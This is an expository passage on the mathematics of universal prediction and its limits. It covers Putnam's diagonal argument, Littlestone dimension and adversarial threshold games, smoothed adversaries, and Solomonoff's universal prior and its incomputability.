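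Putnam's alternative was to rely on the hypotheses that people actually propose. At each point, a scientist predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. This method guarantees that the scientist will eventually adopt the true hypothesis and keep it, but only if someone proposes it. Putnam took this to show that prediction requires theories, and doubted that "a moron (or an electronic computer)" could do science by applying a fixed rule to the observations. But if the hypotheses all came from a computer program, the program and the method would together form a computable predictor, and the adversary could produce a pattern that the program never proposes.

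### How long a general predictor has to be

Legg gave an upper bound on the complexity of the defeating sequence. In Legg's setting, a predictor answers 0 or 1, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Each term of the defeating sequence is the opposite of the predictor's answer, so the predictor is always wrong and never learns the sequence. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor's program and reversing its answers, which takes only a few extra instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is therefore at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant c.

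Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence has complexity above n, and the predictor's complexity must be greater than n − c. Ignoring the constant, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must be at least a million bits long.

A short predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. One that always answers 0 will learn any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But it can't learn every sequence of that complexity.

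Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every infinite sequence that a program of up to n bits produces. Some number h of these programs print forever, and h is built into the predictor. The predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed one bit more than the data contain, then copies the next bit from one that matches the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs that print forever can get that far, and the data have ruled out those that print a different sequence. Storing h takes about n + 1 bits, plus a much smaller number to mark where it ends. Most of the predictor's length is therefore information about which programs print forever, and that information cannot be learned from the sequence.

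Legg concludes that no elegant, highly general theory of computable prediction exists. Beyond a certain n, nobody could even prove that a given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search through all proofs in a formal system until it found one showing that a particular predictor can do this, and then print that predictor. The program would then be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor this general can't have a description much shorter than n bits. So if n is large enough, the system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable systems this limit is around 1,000 bits, and expects that work on very general predictors will eventually have to be mainly experimental.

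These results still allow a short program to learn every sequence anyone could compute in practice. Legg proves that one fixed program learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. The same construction works with any faster-growing computable function in place of 2ⁿ. Every sequence that requires a long predictor is therefore extremely slow to compute.

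In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard compares this limit with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. For n above 400, 2ⁿ exceeds that estimate, so Hibbard concludes that Legg's short program could learn any sequence our universe can generate, and calls it an elegant universal predictor. But the universe could not run the program, because after 400 bits of data it may need about 10²⁴¹ steps to make its next prediction. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor efficient enough to run could do as well.

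### Predictors and evaders with limited computing power

Hibbard turns the proof into a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round the predictor guesses the bit that the evader will produce, and each program receives all of the other's earlier outputs as input. The predictor wins the round if its guess is correct, and otherwise the evader wins.

Either side can win with enough extra computing power. For any computable limit on the evader's running time, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader within that limit. The predictor simulates all the short evader programs and follows one that fits the play so far. Reversing its outputs gives an evader that eventually beats every predictor within the same limit. A player that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever its opponent does. But a player that uses a pseudorandom generator,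 a program whose output only looks random, loses to an opponent with enough computing power to simulate it.

The simulations in this proof are far too large to run, so Hibbard also tested small programs that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's behaviour. Both sides normally started with tables of the same size. After each round, the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space and kept it. When Hibbard made both programs choose at random more often, neither side could keep all the space.

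Hibbard infers that rivals trying to predict each other are in an unstable arms race for computing resources, and suggests that this arms race helps explain growing income inequality, since finance, war and politics involve similar contests. The experiments support this only weakly, because Hibbard reports no win rates and winners gained table space, so any early lead tended to grow. They also do not measure how much winning increases a competitor's resources in real markets or wars.

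Putnam's adversary also has an advantage that a rival may lack, because it can read the predictor's program while the predictor cannot read the adversary's. In *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments*, Klimenko and Klimenko (2020) consider learning algorithms that receive each other's code and then each produce a program to play a game. In games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other, no algorithm can beat every opponent. If one could, an opponent could run it, see which strategy it picks, and choose one that beats it. An algorithm that could always tell whether its opponent would finish running could beat every opponent, so this result is another proof that no program can always tell whether another will finish running.

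### How many sequences defeat a predictor

Putnam's proof produces one defeating sequence for each predictor. Belot shows that, in certain senses, a predictor fails on far more sequences than it learns.

Suppose a predictor guesses each bit of a sequence and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite opening leads to exactly one sequence on which it makes no further mistakes. The finite openings can be put in a list, so the sequences the predictor succeeds on can be listed too. The sequences it fails on are too numerous to list. This holds for every predictor, including those that no program can compute.

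Counting does not settle the matter if success allows endless mistakes, provided their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. A predictor that always predicts 1 succeeds on any sequence that has arbitrary bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. There are too many such sequences to list, so Belot uses a different notion of size. It can be described as a game in which two players take turns adding any finite string of bits to a growing sequence, and one of them tries to keep the result out of a given set. The set is called meagre if this player can always do so. The sequences on which a predictor succeeds form a meagre set, because on every turn this player can add enough wrongly predicted bits to make up at least half of the sequence so far, which prevents the share of mistakes from shrinking to zero.

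If the predictor and the sequences must all be computable, the sequences it predicts successfully and those it fails on are both countable sets. Belot compares the two sets by requiring the player in this game to use a computable strategy. The player can still always win, so the successes are again the smaller set.

This sense of "most" is topological, not probabilistic, as *Pride and Probability* stresses. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence whose share of 1s approaches one half. Yet the sequences whose share of 1s converges at all form a meagre set, because a player can keep the share swinging forever by adding longer and longer runs of 0s and then of 1s. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object on these grounds to a similar argument that Belot made in 2013. They say that the topological standard would require extreme prior beliefs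 about how observed frequencies behave in the long run.

Belot's results therefore show that a predictor can succeed only if the world suits it, not that it will probably fail. Belot describes choosing a way of learning as "a bet about what the world is like", but the results do not help anyone choose a bet. Every predictor has an opposite that reverses its guesses, and Belot notes that the sets of sequences the two eventually predict without mistakes have the same topological structure. Belot adds that learning becomes much easier with stronger assumptions, such as that the data come from repeated tosses of a single biased coin.

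### What the argument leaves standing

Putnam's adversary builds its sequence to defeat one particular predictor, and no computable sequence defeats every computable predictor. Legg notes that a predictor can contain a program for the sequence and run it, and need be only slightly longer than that program. An alternating predictor easily predicts the sequence that defeats Laplace's rule. It also easily predicts all but the first few bits of the sequence that defeats the mixture of the two predictors, provided that it keeps going after a mistake.

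The adversary's general method takes at least as much computation as the predictor, because it has to run the predictor for every bit. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, one can write 101010... without calculating Laplace's fractions. But no shortcut can generate the sequence that defeats Legg's short program in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit, because the program learns to predict every sequence that can be generated that quickly.

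The argument also assumes that the predictor always gives an answer. If the predictor sometimes computes forever, an adversary running it could get stuck and never produce its next bit. Belot describes sequences that open with a run of 1s and then a 0, where the number of 1s identifies a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner that counts the 1s and runs that program will learn every such sequence, but on other data the program may never answer. No predictor that always answers can learn all of these sequences. Belot also reports a result by Karlis Podnieks that a program allowed to sometimes fail to answer can predict every computable sequence correctly except on a share of the bits that shrinks to zero. Anyone using such a program would not know in general whether to keep waiting for an answer.

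Despite Putnam's argument, a computable predictor can also be universally optimal relative to a narrower class of rivals. If a program can list the rivals, it can compute a mixture of them, and the regret bound for mixtures holds even on the sequence built to defeat that mixture.

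## The threshold game: when an adversary chooses the examples

Putnam's adversary can draw on every computable pattern. An adversary who also chooses the questions can defeat a learner using a much simpler set of hypotheses, even if the learner knows that set in advance. Suppose each hypothesis is a threshold a between 0 and 1. Each input is also a number between 0 and 1, and its correct label is 1 if it is at least a and 0 otherwise. In each round the adversary chooses an input, and the learner guesses its label and then finds out the correct one.

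### Random questions and chosen questions

If the inputs are independent uniform draws, the problem is easy. After 1,000 examples, the learner can narrow a down to the gap between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Any threshold it picks in that gap can mislabel a new input only if the input also falls there. The nearest example on each side of a is on average at most 1/1,001 away, so the average error is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. Picking the middle of the gap lowers it to about 0.05%. A learner that always picks the middle makes three or four mistakes on average over the first 1,000 inputs, and about one more each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

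Now an adversary chooses the inputs, starting with 1/2. If the learner answers 1, the adversary says the label is 0, which puts the threshold above 1/2, and asks about 3/4 next. If the learner answers 0, the adversary says the label is 1 and asks about 1/4. It keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval and declaring every guess wrong. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes. The remaining interval is about a millionth wide, and any threshold inside it fits all 20 labels.

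Since that threshold makes no mistakes, the learner's regret against it is 20 after 20 rounds, and the adversary can increase the regret by one in every further round. So no deterministic learner can be universally optimal relative to the class of all thresholds. Guessing at random only halves the expected regret, because the adversary can ask about midpoints and choose each label by tossing a coin.

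The adversary needs to choose its questions as the game goes on. If it had to publish 20 questions in advance, thresholds could label them in only 21 ways. The learner could then predict the label given by most of the labelings still consistent with the earlier answers. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining labelings, so the learner would make at most four mistakes. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives a bound of two mistakes for thresholds when the learner can choose the order of the questions.

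### The Littlestone dimension

In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the quantity that determines how many mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary's plan is a tree of questions, where each question has one branch for each of the two labels, leading to the next question. In the threshold game, 1/2 is at the top, 1/4 and 3/4 are below it, and so on. A class of hypotheses shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

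An adversary with a shattered tree of depth d can force d mistakes by always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's guess. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) gives a short proof that a learner can also keep to d mistakes if no deeper tree is shattered. For each input, the learner splits the surviving hypotheses by the label they give it and predicts the label of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because placing this input above their two trees would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves a group of lower dimension. So a learner can guarantee a bounded number of mistakes exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

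Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable from random examples. An infinite class can still have a low Littlestone dimension. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) gives the example of functions that output 1 on at most k inputs. This class has dimension k, since a learner can answer 0 except on inputs where it has already seen a 1. The paper calls classes of finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived".

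Limiting the precision of the thresholds makes the dimension finite. Daga and Ramu (2026) state in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that a set of c thresholds has dimension log₂ c, rounded down. Forcing 20 mistakes therefore takes 2²⁰ thresholds, or about a million. If thresholds had only six decimal places, a learner using binary search would make at most 19 mistakes.

Daga and Ramu also work out the exact dimension when the inputs labelled 1 form an interval, with a cut-off at each end. An obvious method is to answer 0 until the first 1 appears, and then run a binary search for each end. On a line of seven points, an adversary can force this method to make five mistakes, but the best learner makes at most four. For 50,847 of the line lengths below 100,000, the method makes one more mistake than the best learner in the worst case.

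### What a prior adds

A learner with a prior can do without a finite Littlestone dimension if the class is countable, meaning that its hypotheses fit in a list. It gives each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights summing to one. For each input it adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that say 0 and of those that say 1, and predicts the label with the larger total. When the correct label arrives, it deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. If the learner made a mistake, the deleted hypotheses held at least half of the remaining weight. After M mistakes, the survivors weigh at most 2⁻ᴹ in total. The true hypothesis always survives, so its weight w satisfies

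$$w \le 2^{-M}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

This bound on mistakes equals the bound on a mixture's regret under log loss. The learner predicts by weighted majority vote. If no hypothesis fits all the labels, the learner can reduce the weight of those that are wrong instead of deleting them, but it can no longer keep its regret bounded. Lu shows that with coin-toss labels the regret grows at least in proportion to √T over T rounds, even when the class has only two hypotheses.

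Suppose every threshold is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. A prior could put weight 1/2 on the threshold 1/2, split a weight of 1/4 equally between the thresholds 1/4 and 3/4, split a weight of 1/8 equally among the four odd eighths, and so on. If the true threshold is 1/2, the learner makes at most one mistake. If it is 3/4, which has weight 1/8, the learner makes at most three. A threshold that takes 20 binary digits to write has weight 2⁻³⁹, so the learner makes at most 39 mistakes.

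An adversary facing this learner can force 20 mistakes only if every surviving threshold has a weight below one in a million. It therefore has to choose thresholds with low prior weight to force many mistakes. Changing the prior to reduce the mistakes it can force on some of these thresholds lets it force more on others.

The bound also depends on the adversary eventually settling on a threshold. If it never does, it can keep asking about midpoints forever. After every round, some fraction still fits all the examples so far, but the total weight of the fractions that fit shrinks towards zero.

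### Why real-valued thresholds escape the bound

The real numbers between 0 and 1 can't all be put in a list, so no prior can give all of them positive weight. For every threshold with zero weight, log₂(1/w) is infinite. A prior spread evenly over the interval gives every single threshold zero weight. With this prior, the weighted vote picks the middle of the gap as its threshold, and an adversary who asks about the midpoint makes it wrong in every round.

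An infinite bound does not by itself prove that a learner will do badly. To show that a learner can do badly, the adversary must commit to one real threshold in advance and still force endless mistakes. Lu points out that choosing plain midpoints can fail to meet this requirement. Suppose the questions are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, with label 0 for the first and 1 for the rest. The threshold would have to be above 1/2 but no higher than any later question, which is impossible because the later questions get arbitrarily close to 1/2.

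In Lu's remedy, the adversary discards a quarter of the remaining interval from each end after every answer, then asks about the midpoint of what is left. The intervals now close in on a number that fits all the labels and that the adversary never asks about. Since the adversary can work out a deterministic learner's guesses beforehand, it can choose this number as the threshold before the game starts, and the learner will be wrong in every round.

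If the learner is a computer program, another program can carry out this construction, so the threshold is a computable number. This is Putnam's result for a class where every hypothesis is a single threshold.

Lu proves that a learner can have a finite mistake bound for each hypothesis, whatever the questions, if and only if the hypothesis class is a union of countably many classes, each of finite Littlestone dimension. Individual hypotheses therefore don't need positive weight if the learner can order the classes that contain them. Lu's learner runs Littlestone's method on every class in parallel, and in each round it follows the class with the smallest sum of mistakes so far and position in the list. If the true hypothesis is in the k-th class and that class has dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² mistakes. Someone still has to choose the order, and the learner may make many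 mistakes if the true hypothesis is in a late class.

The same condition applies when the questions are drawn at random from an unknown distribution. Real-valued thresholds don't meet it, so even with uniform random questions the mistakes never end, though their share of all guesses shrinks to zero.

### Adversaries who must add randomness

An adversary who can place each question exactly where it wants may be too strong a model of the world. The simplex method for linear programming posed a similar problem, because it is fast in practice but extremely slow on some specially built inputs. Spielman and Teng's "smoothed analysis" explains the difference by adding a little random noise to the worst input. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari applied the idea to online prediction in *Online Learning* (2011), with thresholds as an example.

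Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, let the adversary choose a probability distribution in each round, after seeing everything that has happened so far, and nature then draws the input from it. The distribution μ must be σ-smooth, which means that for every set A of inputs

$$\mu(A)\le\frac{U(A)}{\sigma},$$

where U is the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs are uniform. With σ = 0.01 the adversary can concentrate on any hundredth of the interval, but no further. Once the remaining interval is a millionth wide, at most one question in 10,000 falls inside it on average.

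A learner that knows this needs to consider only finitely many thresholds. Suppose σ = 0.01, the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the learner considers a million evenly spaced thresholds. One of them is within half a millionth of the true threshold, and the two disagree only about inputs that fall between them. The adversary can produce such an input with probability at most 1/20,000 per round, so the two disagree at most 0.5 times on average over the whole game. A weighted vote that starts with equal weight on each of the million thresholds will therefore make only a few dozen mistakes on average.

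This calculation assumes that the true threshold is fixed in advance. An adaptive adversary could instead wait to see where the inputs land, and then choose a threshold in a place where several happen to be close together. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this gains it little. With high probability, all its inputs belong to a larger pool of independent uniform draws, with roughly 1/σ draws for each round, and such a pool is rarely crowded in any one small place. For a class of VC dimension d, they bound the expected regret after T rounds by

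$$\sqrt{Td\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}+d\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also show that no learner can do much better on every such class. Since σ appears only inside a logarithm, even a small amount of forced randomness makes thresholds learnable.

The evenly spaced thresholds are a prior that suits uniform noise. If the inputs clustered within a billionth of some unknown point, all million thresholds might miss the cluster. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) replaces the uniform distribution with a fixed one the learner does not know. Its algorithm builds finite sets of hypotheses from the inputs it has seen, and its average regret still goes to zero, even when no hypothesis in the class fits all the labels.

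Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, find the weakest restriction on the adversary that makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable. The adversary must choose from a family of distributions that is generalised smooth, meaning that there is a fixed distribution μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(ε) going to 0 as ε does, such that μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) for every μ in the family and every set A. One algorithm works for all such families and does not need the family as an input. If the family is not generalised smooth, then for some ordering of the inputs, no learner can bring its average error on thresholds in that ordering down to zero.

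The proof of the second part recreates the threshold game. When the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, and the adversary can make the next input land in any one of them with at least some fixed probability ε. The adversary assigns each region a fraction, treats the regions as points on a line, and plays its midpoint strategy on them. The input lands in the chosen region only some of the time, but often enough to force mistakes in a fixed share of the rounds. To handle every class of finite VC dimension, a learner therefore has to assume that the world has as much randomness as the condition requires.

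A weaker condition may be enough for one particular class. Blanchard and Kpotufe reuse the tree of questions, but require the adversary to have at least probability ε in each round of drawing a question that lets the game continue whichever answer is given. A class is learnable against an adaptive adversary if and only if, for every ε above zero, there is a limit to how many such rounds the adversary can guarantee. If the adversary may use any distribution, that limit is the Littlestone dimension.

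### Learners that succeed wherever any learner could

Another way to weaken the adversary is to let it choose the inputs freely but excuse the learner wherever every learner would fail. Steve Hanneke proposed this standard in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017). A data process is any rule for generating inputs, random or not. It admits universal learning if a single learner's average error goes to zero with probability 1, whichever function labels the inputs, excluding functions too irregular for probability theory to handle. A learner is optimistically universal if it achieves this on every process that admits universal learning.

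Hanneke argues in *Open Problem* (2021) that anyone who sets out to reach a goal already assumes it can be reached, so the best strategy is one that needs no other assumption. Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way.

Hanneke offered $5,000 for settling whether such a learner exists, and $1,000 for settling whether a proposed condition describes the processes that admit universal learning. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered yes to both. The condition is that however one divides the input space into countably many regions, the number of regions that contain any of the first T inputs, divided by T, goes to zero with probability 1 as T grows. Hanneke had already shown that the condition is necessary. If inputs keep landing in new regions at a steady rate, each region's label could be set by coin toss, and the learner would mislabel, on average, half of the inputs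 that land in a new region.

Blanchard's learner is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest earlier one. The plain rule fails on some learnable processes because a few misleading examples can be used as the nearest neighbour repeatedly. Blanchard's version deletes an example once it has been used twice. It is universally reliable in one sense, and does not require the labelling function to be computable. But it guarantees nothing in the threshold game, because the adversary never repeats a question, so if each question is its own region, T questions visit T regions.

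Telling the learner that the function is a threshold rules out an optimistically universal learner. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, prove that for thresholds, every process has a learner that succeeds on it. For example, a learner that knows the whole sequence of inputs in advance can take a majority vote over the possible labellings, and makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes on the first T inputs. But each learner fails on some process, namely the inputs that the adversary would choose against it. An optimistically universal learner must succeed on every process where some learner can, so this failure disqualifies it. It would not if all functions were allowed, because then no learner could succeed on that process.

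Blanchard and Kpotufe nonetheless construct what they call an optimistic learner for thresholds. Their standard permits more failures than Hanneke and Wang's, because the learner has to succeed only on families of distributions for which a single learner can handle every adversary. No learner can do this for a family that lets the adversary place each question exactly where it likes, so theirs doesn't have to. Hanneke and Wang judge each sequence of questions separately, and count a sequence as learnable if a learner designed for it alone succeeds.

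## Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over computer programs, aiming for a system of induction at least as good as any other anyone might propose. Leonid Levin gave the idea a rigorous form a few years later. The resulting predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof no program can compute it. Its defenders think it is close enough to computable to serve as the ideal that practical methods approximate.

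### A machine fed with coin tosses

The definition uses a type of universal computer called a monotone machine. It reads its program one bit at a time, writes its output one bit at a time, and cannot erase anything it has written. Suppose a fair coin decides every bit of the program. Most of the programs that come up do nothing interesting, but some print a pattern. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so

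$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where U is the reference machine and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum counts each program only as far as the last bit the machine has to read before it has printed x, so adding useless bits to the end of a program does not count it again.

The predicted probability that a 1 will follow x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose only two programs print thirty 1s. One is 20 bits long and prints 1s forever, and the other is 35 bits long and switches to 0s after the thirtieth 1. The shorter program has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight, so after thirty 1s the predicted probability of another 1 is about 0.99997.

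*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the same weights from indifference. Suppose all 20-bit strings are equally likely as programs. If a machine needs only the first 5 bits to print x, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 of the strings print x in this way. A 10-bit program accounts for only 1,024. Treating all strings alike therefore gives short programs more weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

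Although every program in the sum is deterministic, the prior also covers patterns that involve chance. A universal machine can read the first few bits as the code for another machine, and then pass the remaining random bits to that machine. If the second machine copies its input, its output is a series of fair coin tosses. If it reads two bits at a time and writes a 0 when both are 0 and a 1 otherwise, its output is a coin that gives 1 three-quarters of the time. Grouping the programs by the machine they call up turns the sum into a mixture,

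$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-|c_i|}\,\nu_i(x),$$

where cᵢ is the code for machine i and νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, fed with random bits, prints something beginning with x. A prior over programs is thus also a mixture predictor whose pool contains every computable source of data, with or without chance.

### The bound on prediction error

Because M is a mixture, the regret bound for mixtures applies to it. Let μ be the true source of the data and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity. The weight of μ in the mixture is about 2 to the power of −K(μ), so M's regret against a predictor that knows μ is at most K(μ) bits, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. In each round, the expected extra log loss, measured with natural logarithms, is at least the squared gap between M's forecast and the true probability. Adding up the rounds gives the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

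$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+\text{constant}.$$

Here x with the subscript "<t" is the data before step t. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so the average number of such forecasts is at most about 69,300, however long the sequence is.

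The bound does not determine when the errors will occur, since a source may behave simply for a long time and then change. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a tighter bound on future errors, which depends on how complex the source is given the data so far. Their example is a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound is proportional to that complexity, but after one full copy of the image, a very short program can produce the rest by copying, so the bound on future errors becomes small.

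M behaves oddly after a long run of 1s. After n of them, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2 to the power of −K(n), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A round number such as 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after a million 1s than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this on the grounds that simple numbers turn up more often in nature and technology.

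The prior can also do well on some sources that no program can simulate. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule still learns this chance, because it only counts heads and tails. The rule is a short program, so M has bounded regret against it and learns the chance too. In general, M does almost as well as any computable predictor on any data, so it is universally optimal relative to those predictors.

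### Programs that may never finish

Some programs in the sum print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. Solomonoff's prior has to include these programs, and including them is how it avoids Putnam's first proof.

Sterkenburg explains this with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the functions that always give an answer, and let f(i, x) be the i-th function's answer to input x. Then g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would always give an answer too, but it would differ from the i-th function at input i, for every i, so the supposedly complete list would not contain it. The contradiction disappears if the list may contain functions that sometimes give no answer. Then g can be on the list, say at position 50, as long as its program never finishes on input 50. A program can produce this longer list by writing out every possible program.

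A mixture of only the computable data sources is not itself computable, so it is not one of the sources it mixes. But a program can list all monotone machines, including those that may stop producing output, and a universal monotone machine can run any of them. Solomonoff's prior, M, is the distribution of a universal monotone machine's output when its input is random bits, so M belongs to the class of sources it mixes.

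Admitting these programs causes two problems. First, some probability goes missing. A program that prints 1101 and then gets stuck contributes to M(1101) but not to M(11010) or M(11011), so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than M(1101). M is therefore called a semimeasure instead of a probability measure. Solomonoff suggested rescaling the two next-bit probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. Removing the stuck programs is harder. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for some reference machines, no program can produce estimates that converge to the resulting probabilities.

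The other drawback is that a program can approximate M(x) only from below. It can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go, because a program that has printed nothing so far may yet print x. If a program could always calculate the remaining distance, M would be computable, which Putnam's proof rules out.

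### The second diagonal proof

Each forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Approximating the numerator and denominator from below does not approximate the ratio from below. If the current estimates are 0.003 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.75. If the program then finds more ways to print x and raises its estimate of M(x) to 0.006, the ratio falls to 0.5. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that Solomonoff's escape from Putnam's argument fails at this step, because a method of prediction consists of such ratios.

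Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. They rely on an earlier theorem that on some sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it, as in 00110011, M's forecasts for the copied bits never converge to certainty. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, one could build a source that used those forecasts for the bits in odd positions and copied the rest with certainty. This source would belong to M's pool, so M's regret against it would be bounded. But the two differ only on the copied bits, where M would lose at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the regret would exceed any bound.

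The sequences in this proof are not computable, so they are not counterexamples to M's universal reliability. But they show that a predictor can have bounded regret and still miss an obvious regularity forever. M's regret relative to a simple program that guesses the odd bits and copies the others is bounded only because M predicts the odd bits better than chance, which makes up for its losses on the copied bits.

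Sterkenburg's simpler proof uses runs of 1s, as Putnam's original proof did. Suppose again that a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so M's forecast for another 1 must eventually rise above 1/2 on that sequence. The adversary approximates the forecasts after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on in parallel, until one approximation passes 1/2. Approximations from below never exceed the true value, so the true forecast is also above 1/2. The adversary then writes the 1s that precede that forecast, followed by a 0.

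The adversary then considers the sequence that continues from there with 1s forever. This sequence is also computable, so M's forecast of another 1 eventually rises above 1/2, and the adversary then writes a 0. Repeating these steps produces an infinite sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. A program generates this sequence, so it is computable, but M gives every 0 in it a probability below 1/2. M would therefore fail to learn the sequence, which contradicts the error bound's guarantee that M learns every computable sequence. So no program can approximate the forecasts from below.

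A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast but may move away from it in the meantime. Sterkenburg considers whether the class of all predictors that programs can approximate in this looser way has a universal predictor. It does not, because Putnam's first proof works again if the adversary has a device that can tell which programs finish. The same is true at every higher level of incomputability.

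Anyone who used such estimates would have to decide when to stop and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole method is computable, and Putnam's adversary can defeat it. If no program could make it, the method is no more usable than M itself. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach is universally reliable but not computable. If reliability is its only remaining advantage, admitting the programs that get stuck gained very little, because a plain mixture of the computable sources is also universally reliable and its probabilities sum to one.

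### How much the reference machine matters

The prior depends on the reference machine. Suppose machine B can run any program for machine A if the program is preceded by a 1,000-bit interpreter. A hypothesis may then have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times as much weight on A as on B. Even so, B predicts long sequences almost as well as A on average. B's prior gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that A's does, so B's total log loss on any sequence is at most 1,000 bits higher than A's, or a millionth of a bit per prediction over a billion predictions.

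However, B may lose all 1,000 bits near the start, for example by giving the correct outcome a probability of about 1/1,000 a hundred times in a row. If only 500 bits of data are available, the guarantee is useless, because assigning each bit a probability of 1/2 would lose only 500 bits.

There is also no limit on how long the interpreter can be. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string and any continuation, one can choose a machine whose prior predicts that continuation. If a machine has a very short program for "green until the given date, then blue", its prior will predict grue emeralds. They reply that the predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow, and suggest putting everything known, up to the whole of science, in front of the data to be predicted. (A related answer builds the background information into the machine.) Their reply works for machines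 fixed in advance but, as with Kolmogorov complexity, not for machines chosen to suit a given sequence.

The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this free choice makes complexity subjective. One commenter suggests that every language has its own bias: English makes it easy to describe agents with minds, while Turing machines make it easy to describe grids of cells that change in discrete steps. Solomonoff's defenders can accept this if the bias disappears as data accumulates. On data from any computable source, the forecasts from any two reference machines' priors converge with probability 1. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two such priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. The choice is more serious for an agent that acts on its predictions, since an early mistake can prevent it from gathering more data.

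### Neth's dilemma

Defenders usually answer that the prior, though incomputable, can be approximated. One can run only the programs up to a certain length, for a limited number of steps, and raise both limits as computers improve. Neth argued in 2023, in a dilemma that Sterkenburg cites, that this answer undermines the earlier one about convergence, because computable approximations do not have to converge with one another.

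Putnam's adversary shows how two computable approximations, A and B, can keep disagreeing. Because A is computable, the adversary can construct a computable sequence on which A never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. Some finite program prints that sequence, and B can include that program. If B gives it a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, B loses at most 500 bits in total and becomes almost certain of each new bit. A and B then disagree by nearly 1/2 or more on every later forecast, although both see the same data. If A and B approximate the priors of different reference machines, the effect of the choice of machine may never disappear.

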